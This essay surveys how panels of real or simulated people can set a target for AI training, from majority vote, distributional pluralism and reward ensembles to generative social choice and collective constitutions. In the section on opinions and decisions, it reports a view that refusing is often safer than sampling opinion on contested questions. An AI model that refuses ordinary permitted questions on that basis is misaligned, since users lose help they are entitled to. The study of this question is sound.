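Majority vote, mean utility and the pooled fit each reduce the panel of one hundred to a single order of A, B and C. Majority vote ranks A first whether 52 personas or all 100 prefer it. Some researchers think a target should keep information about how much people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on average preferences treats variation between people as noise when it is a signal. It adds that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same system.

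### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can represent a variety of views. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

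A survey of 70 works published up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), makes these definitions stricter. The views in an Overton answer must have the support of actual people. A steerable model must follow the requested perspective faithfully, and a change in its answers is not enough. A distributional model must satisfy

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

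where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the fraction of people in group g who give that answer.

Suppose half of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton model describes all three positions. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first argues from that priority. A distributional model gives the three answers in the same proportions as the residents.

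Researchers disagree about whether personalization, which fits a model to one user, is a form of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate topic, because predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a model represents a population's disagreements.

Distributional pluralism is the most directly usable kind for utility control because its target requires only the panel's proportions. An Overton answer needs room for several positions, but the citizen-assembly questions can be answered only with a letter. A steerable model requires someone to choose the perspective.

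### Proportions in the panel of one hundred

Outcome A is the first choice of 52% of the personas, C of 33% and B of 15%. When asked for the best outcome, a model with a majority target always answers A, while a model with a distributional target gives each answer in those proportions. This has the same effect as drawing a persona at random and reporting its favourite, a rule voting theorists call a random dictatorship.

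The rule gives every persona an equal chance to decide, which benefits the 48 personas that majority vote ignores. But it doesn't favor compromise. B gets the smallest share even though nobody ranks it last. C gets more than twice that share, even though 52 personas rank it last. The random answer has an average utility of 0.72, which is better than A's 0.52 but much worse than B's 1.925.

For choices between two outcomes, the distributional target is the vote share, such as 67% for B over C. The citizen-assembly experiment used vote shares as its soft labels.

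How much a distributional target differs from a majority one depends on how divided people are. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,763 pairs of a question and a country from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, covering 2,088 questions and 131 countries. In 56.8% of the pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, which the paper describes as having no clear majority. The threshold is generous, since an answer with 58% support does have a majority, and questions with several possible answers split opinion more easily than choices between two outcomes. Still, a target with only the most popular answers would often leave out 40% of respondents or more.

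Wu and colleagues also tried to predict these splits with personas. They divided each country into demographic groups, had a language model write several perspectives for each group, and averaged the answers. In a test with one model, these predictions were 33% closer to the real national results than predictions that used one perspective per group. A panel with a single persona for each profile may therefore misjudge how much people disagree.

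### Training a model to match a distribution

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that models matched target distributions less well after instruction tuning, the standard training stage that teaches them to follow requests. Models trained with the study's own method did better than the original models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Jo used 70% of the 1,506 questions for training, with the real split of answers as each question's label, and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. Jo measured success by the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, which depends on how much probability must move,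 and how far along the answer scale, to turn one into the other. The mean distance was 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset and 0.13 for the trained model on the test questions.

Part of that improvement may have little to do with learning what people think. Jo also flattened the original model's probabilities by the same factor on every question, which cannot change the order of its answers. This alone reduced the mean distance to 0.17, achieving more than half of the total improvement.

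A related problem appears in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's *Speak vs. Know* (2026). They asked a model to state its answers as percentages and compared these with surveys from 66 countries and regions. The model's answers were second closest to Mongolia's, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. This is probably because Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly across the possible answers, so evenly spread guesses matched it well.

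A model can match a population's overall preferences and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct overall support of 50%. Similarly, a persona panel can produce correct vote shares even if individual personas do not resemble the people they represent.

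Jo also looked for effects beyond the training questions. In an experiment with eight broad topics, training on one topic almost always improved the match on the others. Training on politics, for example, helped considerably with questions about trust in institutions. But the model trained on the main set of opinion questions answered fewer questions correctly in almost all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the answer letters made the model less confident when only one was correct.

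A second model learned the distribution of short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Its MMLU results improved, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Results from a billion-parameter model are weak evidence about much larger ones, but they give researchers a reason to test a retrained model on tasks unrelated to the panel.

### How soft labels harden in action

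A model can learn a vote share exactly and still answer as if the vote had been unanimous. In the choice between A and C, 52 of the 100 personas prefer A, so after successful training on the soft label, the model gives A a probability of 52%. It then answers A about 52 times in 100 if the developers sample from its probabilities, but every time if they use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer.

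The same happens when an agent acts on a fitted utility. A Bradley–Terry fit to the 52% share puts A above C by only log(52/48), or 0.08, but an agent that maximizes utility will still choose A over C every time. If the researchers fit one utility to all three pairs, B comes out slightly ahead of A, and the agent always chooses B. In both cases, the agent's choices don't reflect the proportions in the votes.

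A soft label still gives the 48 opponents of A some influence when outcomes are bundled together, although they lose every direct choice between A and C. If C came with an extra benefit worth 0.1 on the same scale, the agent would choose C over A. A hard label would push the utilities of A and C as far apart as training allowed, so a benefit that small would no longer change the choice.

This problem is more serious if models maximize their fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models they tested chose their highest-utility option on more than 60% of open questions, and that the rate rose with capability. The small model they retrained did so only 30% of the time. Its inconsistency accidentally gives minorities some protection, which a more capable model may not provide.

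Training can also remove minority preferences from a model's responses if developers fit a reward to the votes and then train the model to maximize it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. Suppose that 51% of people prefer one response to another, and the fitted reward represents this split perfectly. A model trained only to maximize the reward will produce the more popular response every time. Because this results from maximizing the reward, a more accurate reward would not prevent it.

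In practice, developers add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The effect appears in Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell's *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). If a fraction p of people prefer the first of two responses and the original model favours neither, the trained model's odds of giving the first are

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

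β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1, a split of 80% to 20% becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%, and the 52% for A over C becomes 69%. With β at 0.01, that 52% becomes 99.97%.

Slocum and colleagues correct this by splitting the penalty into two parts. One keeps the model close to the original, and the other, with strength α, rewards variety in its responses. The exponent then becomes 1/α, so setting α to 1 restores the original odds. Xiao and colleagues found a similar remedy by looking for the penalty that would make a model's probabilities match those implied by the reward. In tests on two models, their penalty reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%, so more than half of it remained in both.

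Slocum and colleagues got their best results short of full proportionality, with α between the standard setting and 1, because the quality of the text declined at higher values. They suspect that noisy data are partly responsible. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which favouring the majority helps to remove. Asking a persona panel the same question repeatedly can show how much of a split is noise.

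### An ensemble of rewards

Keeping several utilities is another way to stop maximization from erasing a minority's preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ensemble of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first one higher equals the fraction of people who prefer it.

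Three rewards are enough to match the vote shares of the panel of one hundred. One ranks the outcomes A, B, C and has a weight of 0.52, another ranks them C, B, A with a weight of 0.33, and the last ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.15. The first and last rewards rank B above C, so their combined weight of 0.67 matches the vote share for that pair, and the other two pairs match as well. The developers can then train a separate model on each reward and draw one of the models at random, using the weights as probabilities. This preserves the proportions even if each model maximizes its own reward, because the draw takes place between models.

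The ensemble can be small even when the population is large. Halpern and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the ensemble's shares and the population's, and prove that on the order of 1/ε rewards are enough for an error of ε. In a simple version of the argument, k people are drawn at random. On any pair, the mean squared difference between their vote share and the population's is at most 1/(4k), so some set of k people must do at least that well on average across pairs. Twenty-five people are therefore enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical difference of ten percentage points, whatever the population's size.

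Finding a good ensemble is harder if the researchers have only the vote shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated one unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They use an approximate procedure instead:

1. Train one reward on the vote shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the true one.
3. Train another reward to predict these remaining errors.
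4. Add it to the ensemble, readjust all the weights and repeat from step 2.

On four datasets with several ratings per comparison, the procedure's ensembles of two to four rewards often had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward that always sides with one response could achieve. The improvement levelled off at around six rewards. This comparison favours the ensemble, because a single Bradley–Terry reward also predicts the fraction of raters who prefer each response and so is not subject to the same limit. Unlike the Bradley–Terry reward, the ensemble has members that can each be maximized without losing those proportions.

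Researchers also cannot tell from vote shares which ensemble is the true one. Suppose 19 personas rank the outcomes A, B, C, another 33 rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 48 rank them B, C, A. All three vote shares match those in the original panel, but nobody ranks C first. A calibrated ensemble could therefore contain factions that do not exist. The problem disappears if the researchers know which persona gave each answer, because the hundred personas themselves are a perfectly calibrated ensemble.

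An ensemble also has no single target utility. If the developers draw a new reward for every choice, the model may choose A over B, then B over C, then C over A, because each choice follows a different group's preferences. If they draw one reward for each copy of the model, every copy is consistent, but its users get a model that follows the preferences of whichever group was drawn.

### Population-proportional alignment

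Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each option a probability in proportion to the people who rank it first, using only anonymous pairwise votes. They ask a rule to meet four conditions, which they call axioms:

1. Moving an option up in people's rankings never lowers its probability (monotonicity).
2. The rule favours an option that everybody prefers (Pareto efficiency).
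3. Each option's probability is at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first (population-proportional alignment).
4. A group that misreports its preferences cannot push its favourite's probability above a limit set by the group's size (population-bounded manipulability).

A random dictatorship meets all four, but it requires knowing everybody's first choice, which vote shares do not determine. Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits on first-choice shares. Anyone who ranks an option first votes for it in every pair, so its first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest vote share. In the panel of one hundred, the lowest vote shares are 52% for A, 48% for B and 33% for C. Dividing each by their total of 133% gives probabilities of 39% for A, 36% for B and 25% for C.

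Each outcome gets at least 1/1.33, or 75%, of the probability that its first-choice share would justify. B gets much more than its 15% because the votes are consistent with it being the favourite of 48 personas. Allowing for missing information in this way happens to help the compromise, and the average utility rises to 1.02.

The fourth condition is weaker than it sounds, because the general limit is halfway between the group's share of the population and 100%. A group with 15% of the population could in principle reach 57.5%. Personas have no obvious reason to vote strategically, although someone who writes their prompts might have one.

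No rule can satisfy the third condition and also always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. In the panel that winner is A, so always choosing it would mean giving A a probability of 100% and leaving none for the options favoured by the other 48 personas. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves the rule gradually between the two aims by giving extra weight to options with high upper limits.

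The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the proportional end, its choice beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional probability. At the other end, the win rate rose to 78%, the same as for standard training on a single reward, but some films with supporters got no probability. In tests on language models, the new method usually gave minorities more probability than a standard method did, though on one task the smallest ratio rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

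The method is less useful for a persona panel, because researchers can ask the personas for their favourites directly. It suits data like those from the citizen-assembly experiment, but even there its guarantee is weak because the list of outcomes is long. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on vote shares can guarantee a value of α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of options. For 373 outcomes, that limit is about half a percent. Their definition of proportionality also considers only first choices, while a target utility has to rank the other outcomes too.

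### Opinions, decisions and facts

The main objection to a distributional target is that answering at random may suit survey questions but not factual questions or decisions. If 15% of personas hold a false belief about vaccines, a perfectly calibrated model repeats it 15% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. They call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or nearly everyone would agree with it, and reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive or a significant part of the population would agree with it. This limit would help, but somebody has to set it, and popularity alone is not a sound basis for it when a false belief is widespread.

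Random decisions can do more harm than random answers. Suppose one persona in a hundred preferred an asteroid strike to a carbon tax. An agent that chose between them a million times a day, in proportion to the panel's preferences, would choose the strike about 10,000 times a day. Sorensen and colleagues agree that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one can be useful when a system must act. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a sample of public opinion on highly contested questions. They also show how to remove rewards that conflict with most people's preferences unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration.

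Defenders of distributional targets can reply that a model may report a split without choosing its answers at random to match it. It could tell a user that 52 of 100 personas prefer A, or give a list of statements that represents each faction in proportion. Models are fairly good at describing such splits. When Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer as people from particular countries, the percentages the models stated scored 0.84 to 0.88 for similarity to real opinion, where 1 is a perfect match. The probabilities behind their actual answers scored 0.77 to 0.80 and were much too concentrated on one option.

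But the models could describe a split accurately without answering accordingly. On 37% of the questions, a model's most likely answer differed from the one to which it assigned the highest percentage. Accurate descriptions are therefore not enough for utility control, which is supposed to change a model's choices.

A defender can also accept randomness in some decisions. When every option is tolerable and the choice comes up often, a random draw sometimes gives the minority what it prefers, as in Diamond's coin toss. This argument works well for dividing a park's opening hours between dog owners and joggers, but poorly for a national carbon tax, which people need to be able to plan around. Distributional targets are therefore best suited to models that describe or simulate public opinion. For an agent that acts, the vote shares are still worth keeping as a record of how divided the panel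 was, but developers also need a rule for what the agent should do when the panel disagrees.

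## The case for letting the panel choose a text

Every rule so far takes a list of outcomes that researchers wrote before the panel voted. If the only options are a carbon tax and no carbon tax, the panel cannot choose a tax that returns its revenue to poorer households, even if nearly every persona would like that best. In generative social choice, a language model replaces the fixed list by writing candidate statements. It also predicts how much each person would approve of them, and a voting procedure uses the predictions to decide which statements to keep. The result is a text that could guide a model's training.

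### Writing statements to fit the voters

Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced the approach in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). They point to Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, which offered voters only the status quo or a clean break, although an option in between might have had far more support.

Their method makes two kinds of request to a language model, which they call queries. A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns the person's utility for that statement. A generative query takes a group S and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest utility within the group is greatest:

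GEN(S, r) = the statement α that maximizes the r-th highest value of uᵢ(α) among the members i of S

With a group of 100 and r = 100, the query returns the statement that maximizes the utility of its least enthusiastic reader, which is the maximin rule. With r = 20, the statement has to please only twenty people.

Fish and colleagues want a slate of k statements that represents n people in proportion, and they define this by a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement on the slate must stand for an equal share of the people, or n/k of them. The slate fails if at least n/k people all give some other statement a utility of at least ϑ, while each of them gives their own assigned statement less than ϑ. For 100 people and five statements, the procedure works as follows:

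1. Find the statement whose twentieth-highest utility is greatest.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the twenty people who like it most.
3. Set those twenty aside and repeat with the others until the slate has five statements.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate always meets the condition. Suppose twenty people had a valid complaint about a missing statement. When the procedure assigned a statement to the first of them, all twenty were still unassigned, so the query could have returned the missing statement. The statement it did return must therefore have been one that all twenty people assigned to it, including that first person, liked at least as much as the threshold requires. That person's complaint is then not valid, which contradicts the assumption.

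The panel of one hundred shows how much the size of the slate matters. If A, B and C are the only available statements, a slate of one contains B, the maximin choice. A slate of two contains A, assigned to fifty members of Group 1, and B, assigned to everybody else. Group 2 gets B rather than its favourite, C, because the two remaining members of Group 1 value C at 0.

The condition applies one threshold to everybody, so it assumes that a rating of 5 means the same thing for each person. The gaps between ratings need not mean anything. Stretching everyone's scale in the same way doesn't change the slate, but changing only one person's scale might.

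Language models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query covers too few people, no procedure can guarantee a representative slate. For 100 people and five statements, sixteen people per query is too few. Their proof relies on an artificial case with many statements that each appeal to only one small group. When preferences have more structure, random samples of people are enough, and the necessary sample size does not grow with the population.

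### The abortion pilot

In an August 2024 trial reported in the current version of the paper, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and to rate five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well they captured the person's view. GPT-4o then predicted ratings the researchers had held back. Its average error was 0.93 points, and it put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order. It was worse at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering method to group similar participants and asked GPT-4o only to write a statement for each group.

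The resulting slate had three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legality in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents rated all five. The researchers then assigned twenty people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

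That result is impressive, but the voting procedure explains only a small part of it. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o everybody's answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 of the 100 chose one of the top two ratings. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the twenty needed to break the condition.

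The predictions also drew on much more information than a census profile contains. Participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words and typically spent 26 minutes on the survey. Researchers can ask a persona for a rating directly instead of predicting it, but that rating doesn't show whether the nurse in Ohio would agree.

### Imperfect predictions and a limit on length

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, drop the assumption that the model answers perfectly. They suppose that predicted utilities are wrong by at most β. Generated statements may fall short of the requested utility by up to δ and may attract only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have. The model may also overestimate how long statements are, by a factor that they call μ. Their procedure then guarantees that no group has a complaint if its members would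 gain no more than

2β + δ

or if the group is less than 1/(γμ) times the normal size. With β and δ both equal to 1, twenty people could all be up to three points worse off than necessary without breaking the guarantee, which is a lot on a six-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ. Since β is the largest error, and the 0.93 points in the abortion pilot was an average, the guarantee for a real slate may be very weak. In simulations with random errors, though, the slates were much better than the guarantee requires.

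The other change is a word limit for the whole slate. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone but give the impression of an even split. Boehmer and colleagues instead give each person an equal share of the words, so that nine tenths of the text expresses the majority's opinion. Their procedure starts at the highest level of approval and looks for statements of various lengths that many people approve of at that level. If the supporters' combined shares cover a statement's length, the procedure adds it to the slate and removes the people it represents from the pool. When no group has enough words for a statement, the procedure accepts a lower level of approval.

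PROSE, their implementation, runs on GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, with 160 words per slate, and on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about improving the city, with 164 words per slate. They compared it with four simpler methods and measured people's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 6. They also sampled 100 other statements for each dataset and counted how many would give some group a valid complaint.

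| Dataset | Mean satisfaction, PROSE | Mean satisfaction, best alternative | Complaints, PROSE | Complaints, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE did best on every dataset, although on the obesity reviews its lead in satisfaction over two of the four alternatives could be due to chance. One of those two didn't use the reviews, so relying on GPT-4o's general knowledge of what patients say worked nearly as well as giving it the reviews. No patient or resident rated the slates. GPT-4o also estimated the ratings used in the evaluation, with a different prompt that made it reason first, and these estimates correlated only weakly with the ones PROSE used.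 Boehmer and colleagues present the weak correlation as evidence that the evaluation was independent, but it also suggests that at least one of the two prompts predicts people's opinions badly.

### One text for everybody

Other researchers look for a single statement that the whole group can accept. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 people, mostly in small groups (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. Schulze's rule, a majority method, uses these predicted rankings to pick a statement. Participants then criticise it, and the system revises it.

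Tessler and colleagues designed the system to maximize the group's approval ratings, but its final choice depends on majorities and ignores how strongly anyone approves. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Part of this fairness to dissenters may therefore come from the chance to object, which a persona that casts one vote does not have.

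Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a welfare function as the text is generated. They represent each participant by a language model given that person's opinion. A participant's utility for a text is the sum of the log probabilities their model gives to each successive token, or word fragment. For a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the text with the highest minimum utility across participants (maximin). For a lottery over several texts, they maximize the Nash product of expected probabilities. This ensures that no group can use its share of the lottery, such as 30% for 30 people out of 100, to make one member better off without making another worse off.

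Blair and Larson tested the single-statement method on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each text by how improbable it was under the least satisfied participant's model, so lower scores are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine. However, their method searched for texts that do well on this measure, while the Habermas Machine's statements came from a different language model and had to win approval from human readers. Blair and Larson also found that a text's probability was only weakly correlated with people's ratings of it, and a persona may well approve of a sentence it would never have written. They recommend treating the texts as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

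### From a text to a target utility

To rank outcomes using the chosen text, researchers could give a language model the text and two outcomes, such as a kayak and a carbon tax, and have it choose the outcome that fits the text better. Suppose the panel has adopted the statement "Reduce emissions, but don't raise the cost of living for poor households." The model would use this statement to compare many pairs of outcomes, and the researchers would fit a utility to its choices and train on the result as before. Unlike a table of votes, the text also applies to outcomes nobody had thought of when the panel met.

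The text could also serve directly as a constitution, a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by such principles, and its judgments replace much of the human feedback in training. This training changes how the model responds to users but may affect its preferences over outcomes only indirectly.

Researchers have tried several of these steps with simulated people. Chooi and colleagues had personas rank statements, and Gudiño-Rosero had simulated lawmakers rate how well machine-written "bridging" statements reflected their positions. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025), simulated agents approve or reject the paragraphs of a shared document, much as a panel drafting a constitution would. But nobody appears to have used a text chosen by personas to score a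 list of outcomes and then trained a model on the scores.

### Constitutions from real participants

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, carried out the whole process with people, from public input to a trained model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers had removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained. A clustering method divided the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

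GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The product gives both groups the same influence even if one is larger. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second, and 90% of the first and 50% of the second agree with a statement. Overall agreement is 77%, but the GAC is only 0.45. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores higher, at 0.49.

The process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so every successful statement had the estimated support of at least 72% of each group. As a result, divisive statements drop out, and the constitution doesn't cover the questions on which an aggregation rule matters most. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating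 the choice of principles as an election with several winners. Proportional slates are one way to do that, and they would let some of the divisive statements back in.

The researchers also made many decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, merged similar ones and rephrased them as principles. They stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution had that many. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on nine dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the first model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

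OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used people's judgments to revise the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts, and a reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it left disagreements among participants for later research.

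In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya and colleagues instead have the public set broad objectives and experts write the detailed rules. For questions about mental health, they found objectives that about 96% of Americans supported, and a model's scores for responses under the experts' rules correlated strongly with the experts' own scores (r = 0.84). Such broad agreement is much easier to reach on the aims of mental health advice than on a carbon tax.

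These experiments have had little influence on how companies train their models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the large developers have explored public input but do not seem to have adopted it meaningfully. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms it is still investing in. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public repeatedly revise the constitutions of state-backed models, arguing that a government has a democratic mandate that a company lacks.

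### What the text leaves undecided

A proportional slate deliberately includes conflicting statements. If a model has to choose between a strict abortion law and a liberal one, the five statements from the pilot will conflict. Counting them gives the liberal law a majority, averaging them requires a measure of how strongly each statement favours its side, and drawing one at random sometimes produces the strict law. The researchers therefore still need an aggregation rule, though it now has to combine five statements instead of the preferences of a hundred voters.

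Having fewer voters can also distort the result. Suppose that on a question the slate does not mention, each statement counts as one vote, decided by the majority of its twenty personas. Thirty-three personas could then outvote the other 67 if there were eleven of them in each of three of the five blocs. This is unlikely on the topic that defined the blocs, since their members agree about it, but a panel divided into blocs over abortion may split in almost any way over pets or taxes.

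Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. They study a chatbot that consults simulated individuals before answering a contentious question. They show how to choose perhaps ten out of a thousand so that the ten answers proportionally represent the whole population, but leave combining those answers into one response to future work. Their guarantee also weakens as the simulations differ more from the people they simulate, and their experiments could test only whether the ten represented the other simulations.

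A single consensus text avoids the conflict between statements, but its wording can still be interpreted in different ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five language models judge whether responses complied with 56 rules from a constitution. Their judgements differed on many of the rules, and most of the models tended to interpret the rules broadly. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its ranking model. Its example is a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply in very different ways.

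This discretion could defeat the purpose of utility control. The statement about emissions and poor households doesn't specify how many tonnes of carbon would justify a 1% rise in fuel prices, and a target utility has to settle such questions for hundreds of outcomes. The model that applies the text will settle them by its own preferences, which may be the ones the panel was supposed to replace. Researchers could measure this problem by having several models rank the outcomes with and without the text. If a model's ranking hardly changes without the text, the target comes mostly from that model rather than the panel.

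## The case against a single aggregated target

The developers train the model on what the panel as a whole prefers, whether the panel ranks outcomes or chooses a text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong aim, whichever rule combines the preferences. They object on practical, political and foundational grounds, and propose instead that people agree on norms for each kind of AI system.

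### Objections to aggregating preferences

The practical objection starts from an ambiguity in the word "preference". People may prefer an outcome because it would be good for them, or because they think it best after considering everyone's interests and rights. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The answers are a fair guide to what users would enjoy, but they leave out copyright holders' claims.

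The citizen-assembly experiment asked personas which of two states of the world they would prefer. This question has the same ambiguity. The young electrician in Texas may vote against a carbon tax because it would raise his own fuel bill or because he thinks it would harm the country. A total that mixes these two kinds of answer measures neither the panel's welfare nor its judgement about what is good for the country.

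Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that different questions need different rules. Copyright holders might have a veto over copying. On harmful content, the preferences of the people it would hurt most might get more weight, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. Developers could meet this objection and still aggregate preferences by asking clearer questions and choosing a rule to suit each one.

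The political objection is to a single powerful system that works out everybody's preferences and maximises them. Such a system would face the same planning problem as a centrally planned economy, which markets can sometimes solve exponentially more efficiently. Developers also have no incentive to build an impartial system, since they depend on investors and on the governments that regulate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect "a tyranny of creator values" instead.

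The planning problem matters little for a small model that answers questionnaires, but the worry about creators still applies. In the citizen-assembly experiment, the researchers chose the outcomes and shaped the personas' politics without input from any citizen.

The basic objection is that a utility requires people to compare every pair of outcomes, and they cannot always do so. Adding a small bonus to one outcome can distinguish this inability from indifference. Suppose somebody cannot choose between saving an ancient forest and saving a cathedral. If they are indifferent, an extra $100 with the forest should lead them to choose it. If they still cannot choose, no utility fits their preferences, because the cathedral would need the same utility as the forest both with and without the $100.

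The experiment could not detect this, because it accepted only a letter as an answer. When a model's answers split evenly between two options, the fitted utility treats the split as indifference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that comparisons between people are even harder, and that expected-utility theory, on which Harsanyi's theorem relies, cannot justify them. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another, but the experiment's list is far broader, ranging from kayaks to asteroid strikes.

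### Norms for a role

Instead of using an aggregate, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train each system to follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would help its user without harming others, and when the user faced a hard choice, it would explain the options without pretending to know which is best. The reasons for accepting these norms should be ones that no affected person could reasonably reject.

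Critics of a single aggregated target argue that much existing training already relies on norms instead. When a company asks annotators which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful, it learns how well the responses meet a standard and little about what the annotators want for themselves. Norms also require less information than a utility over every outcome, and self-interested parties can agree to them without sharing a view of the good.

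The obvious difficulty is what to do when people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms people would agree to if they negotiated. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own version. If it could do serious harm, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

These answers are weakest for the questions that divide a panel most. A national carbon tax affects everybody, so separate systems for supporters and opponents do not help an agent that must act for both. Predicting what people would agree to also requires a model of those people, which brings back the problems of simulated citizens. Still, norms could settle many questions before any panel has to vote, leaving a much shorter list of outcomes for a target utility to rank.

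### What a panel is for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives three possible reasons for developers to listen to annotators, and the appropriate aggregation rule depends on which reason applies. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts, including what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

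| Purpose of the panel | Who should be on it | Fitting rule |
|---|---|---|
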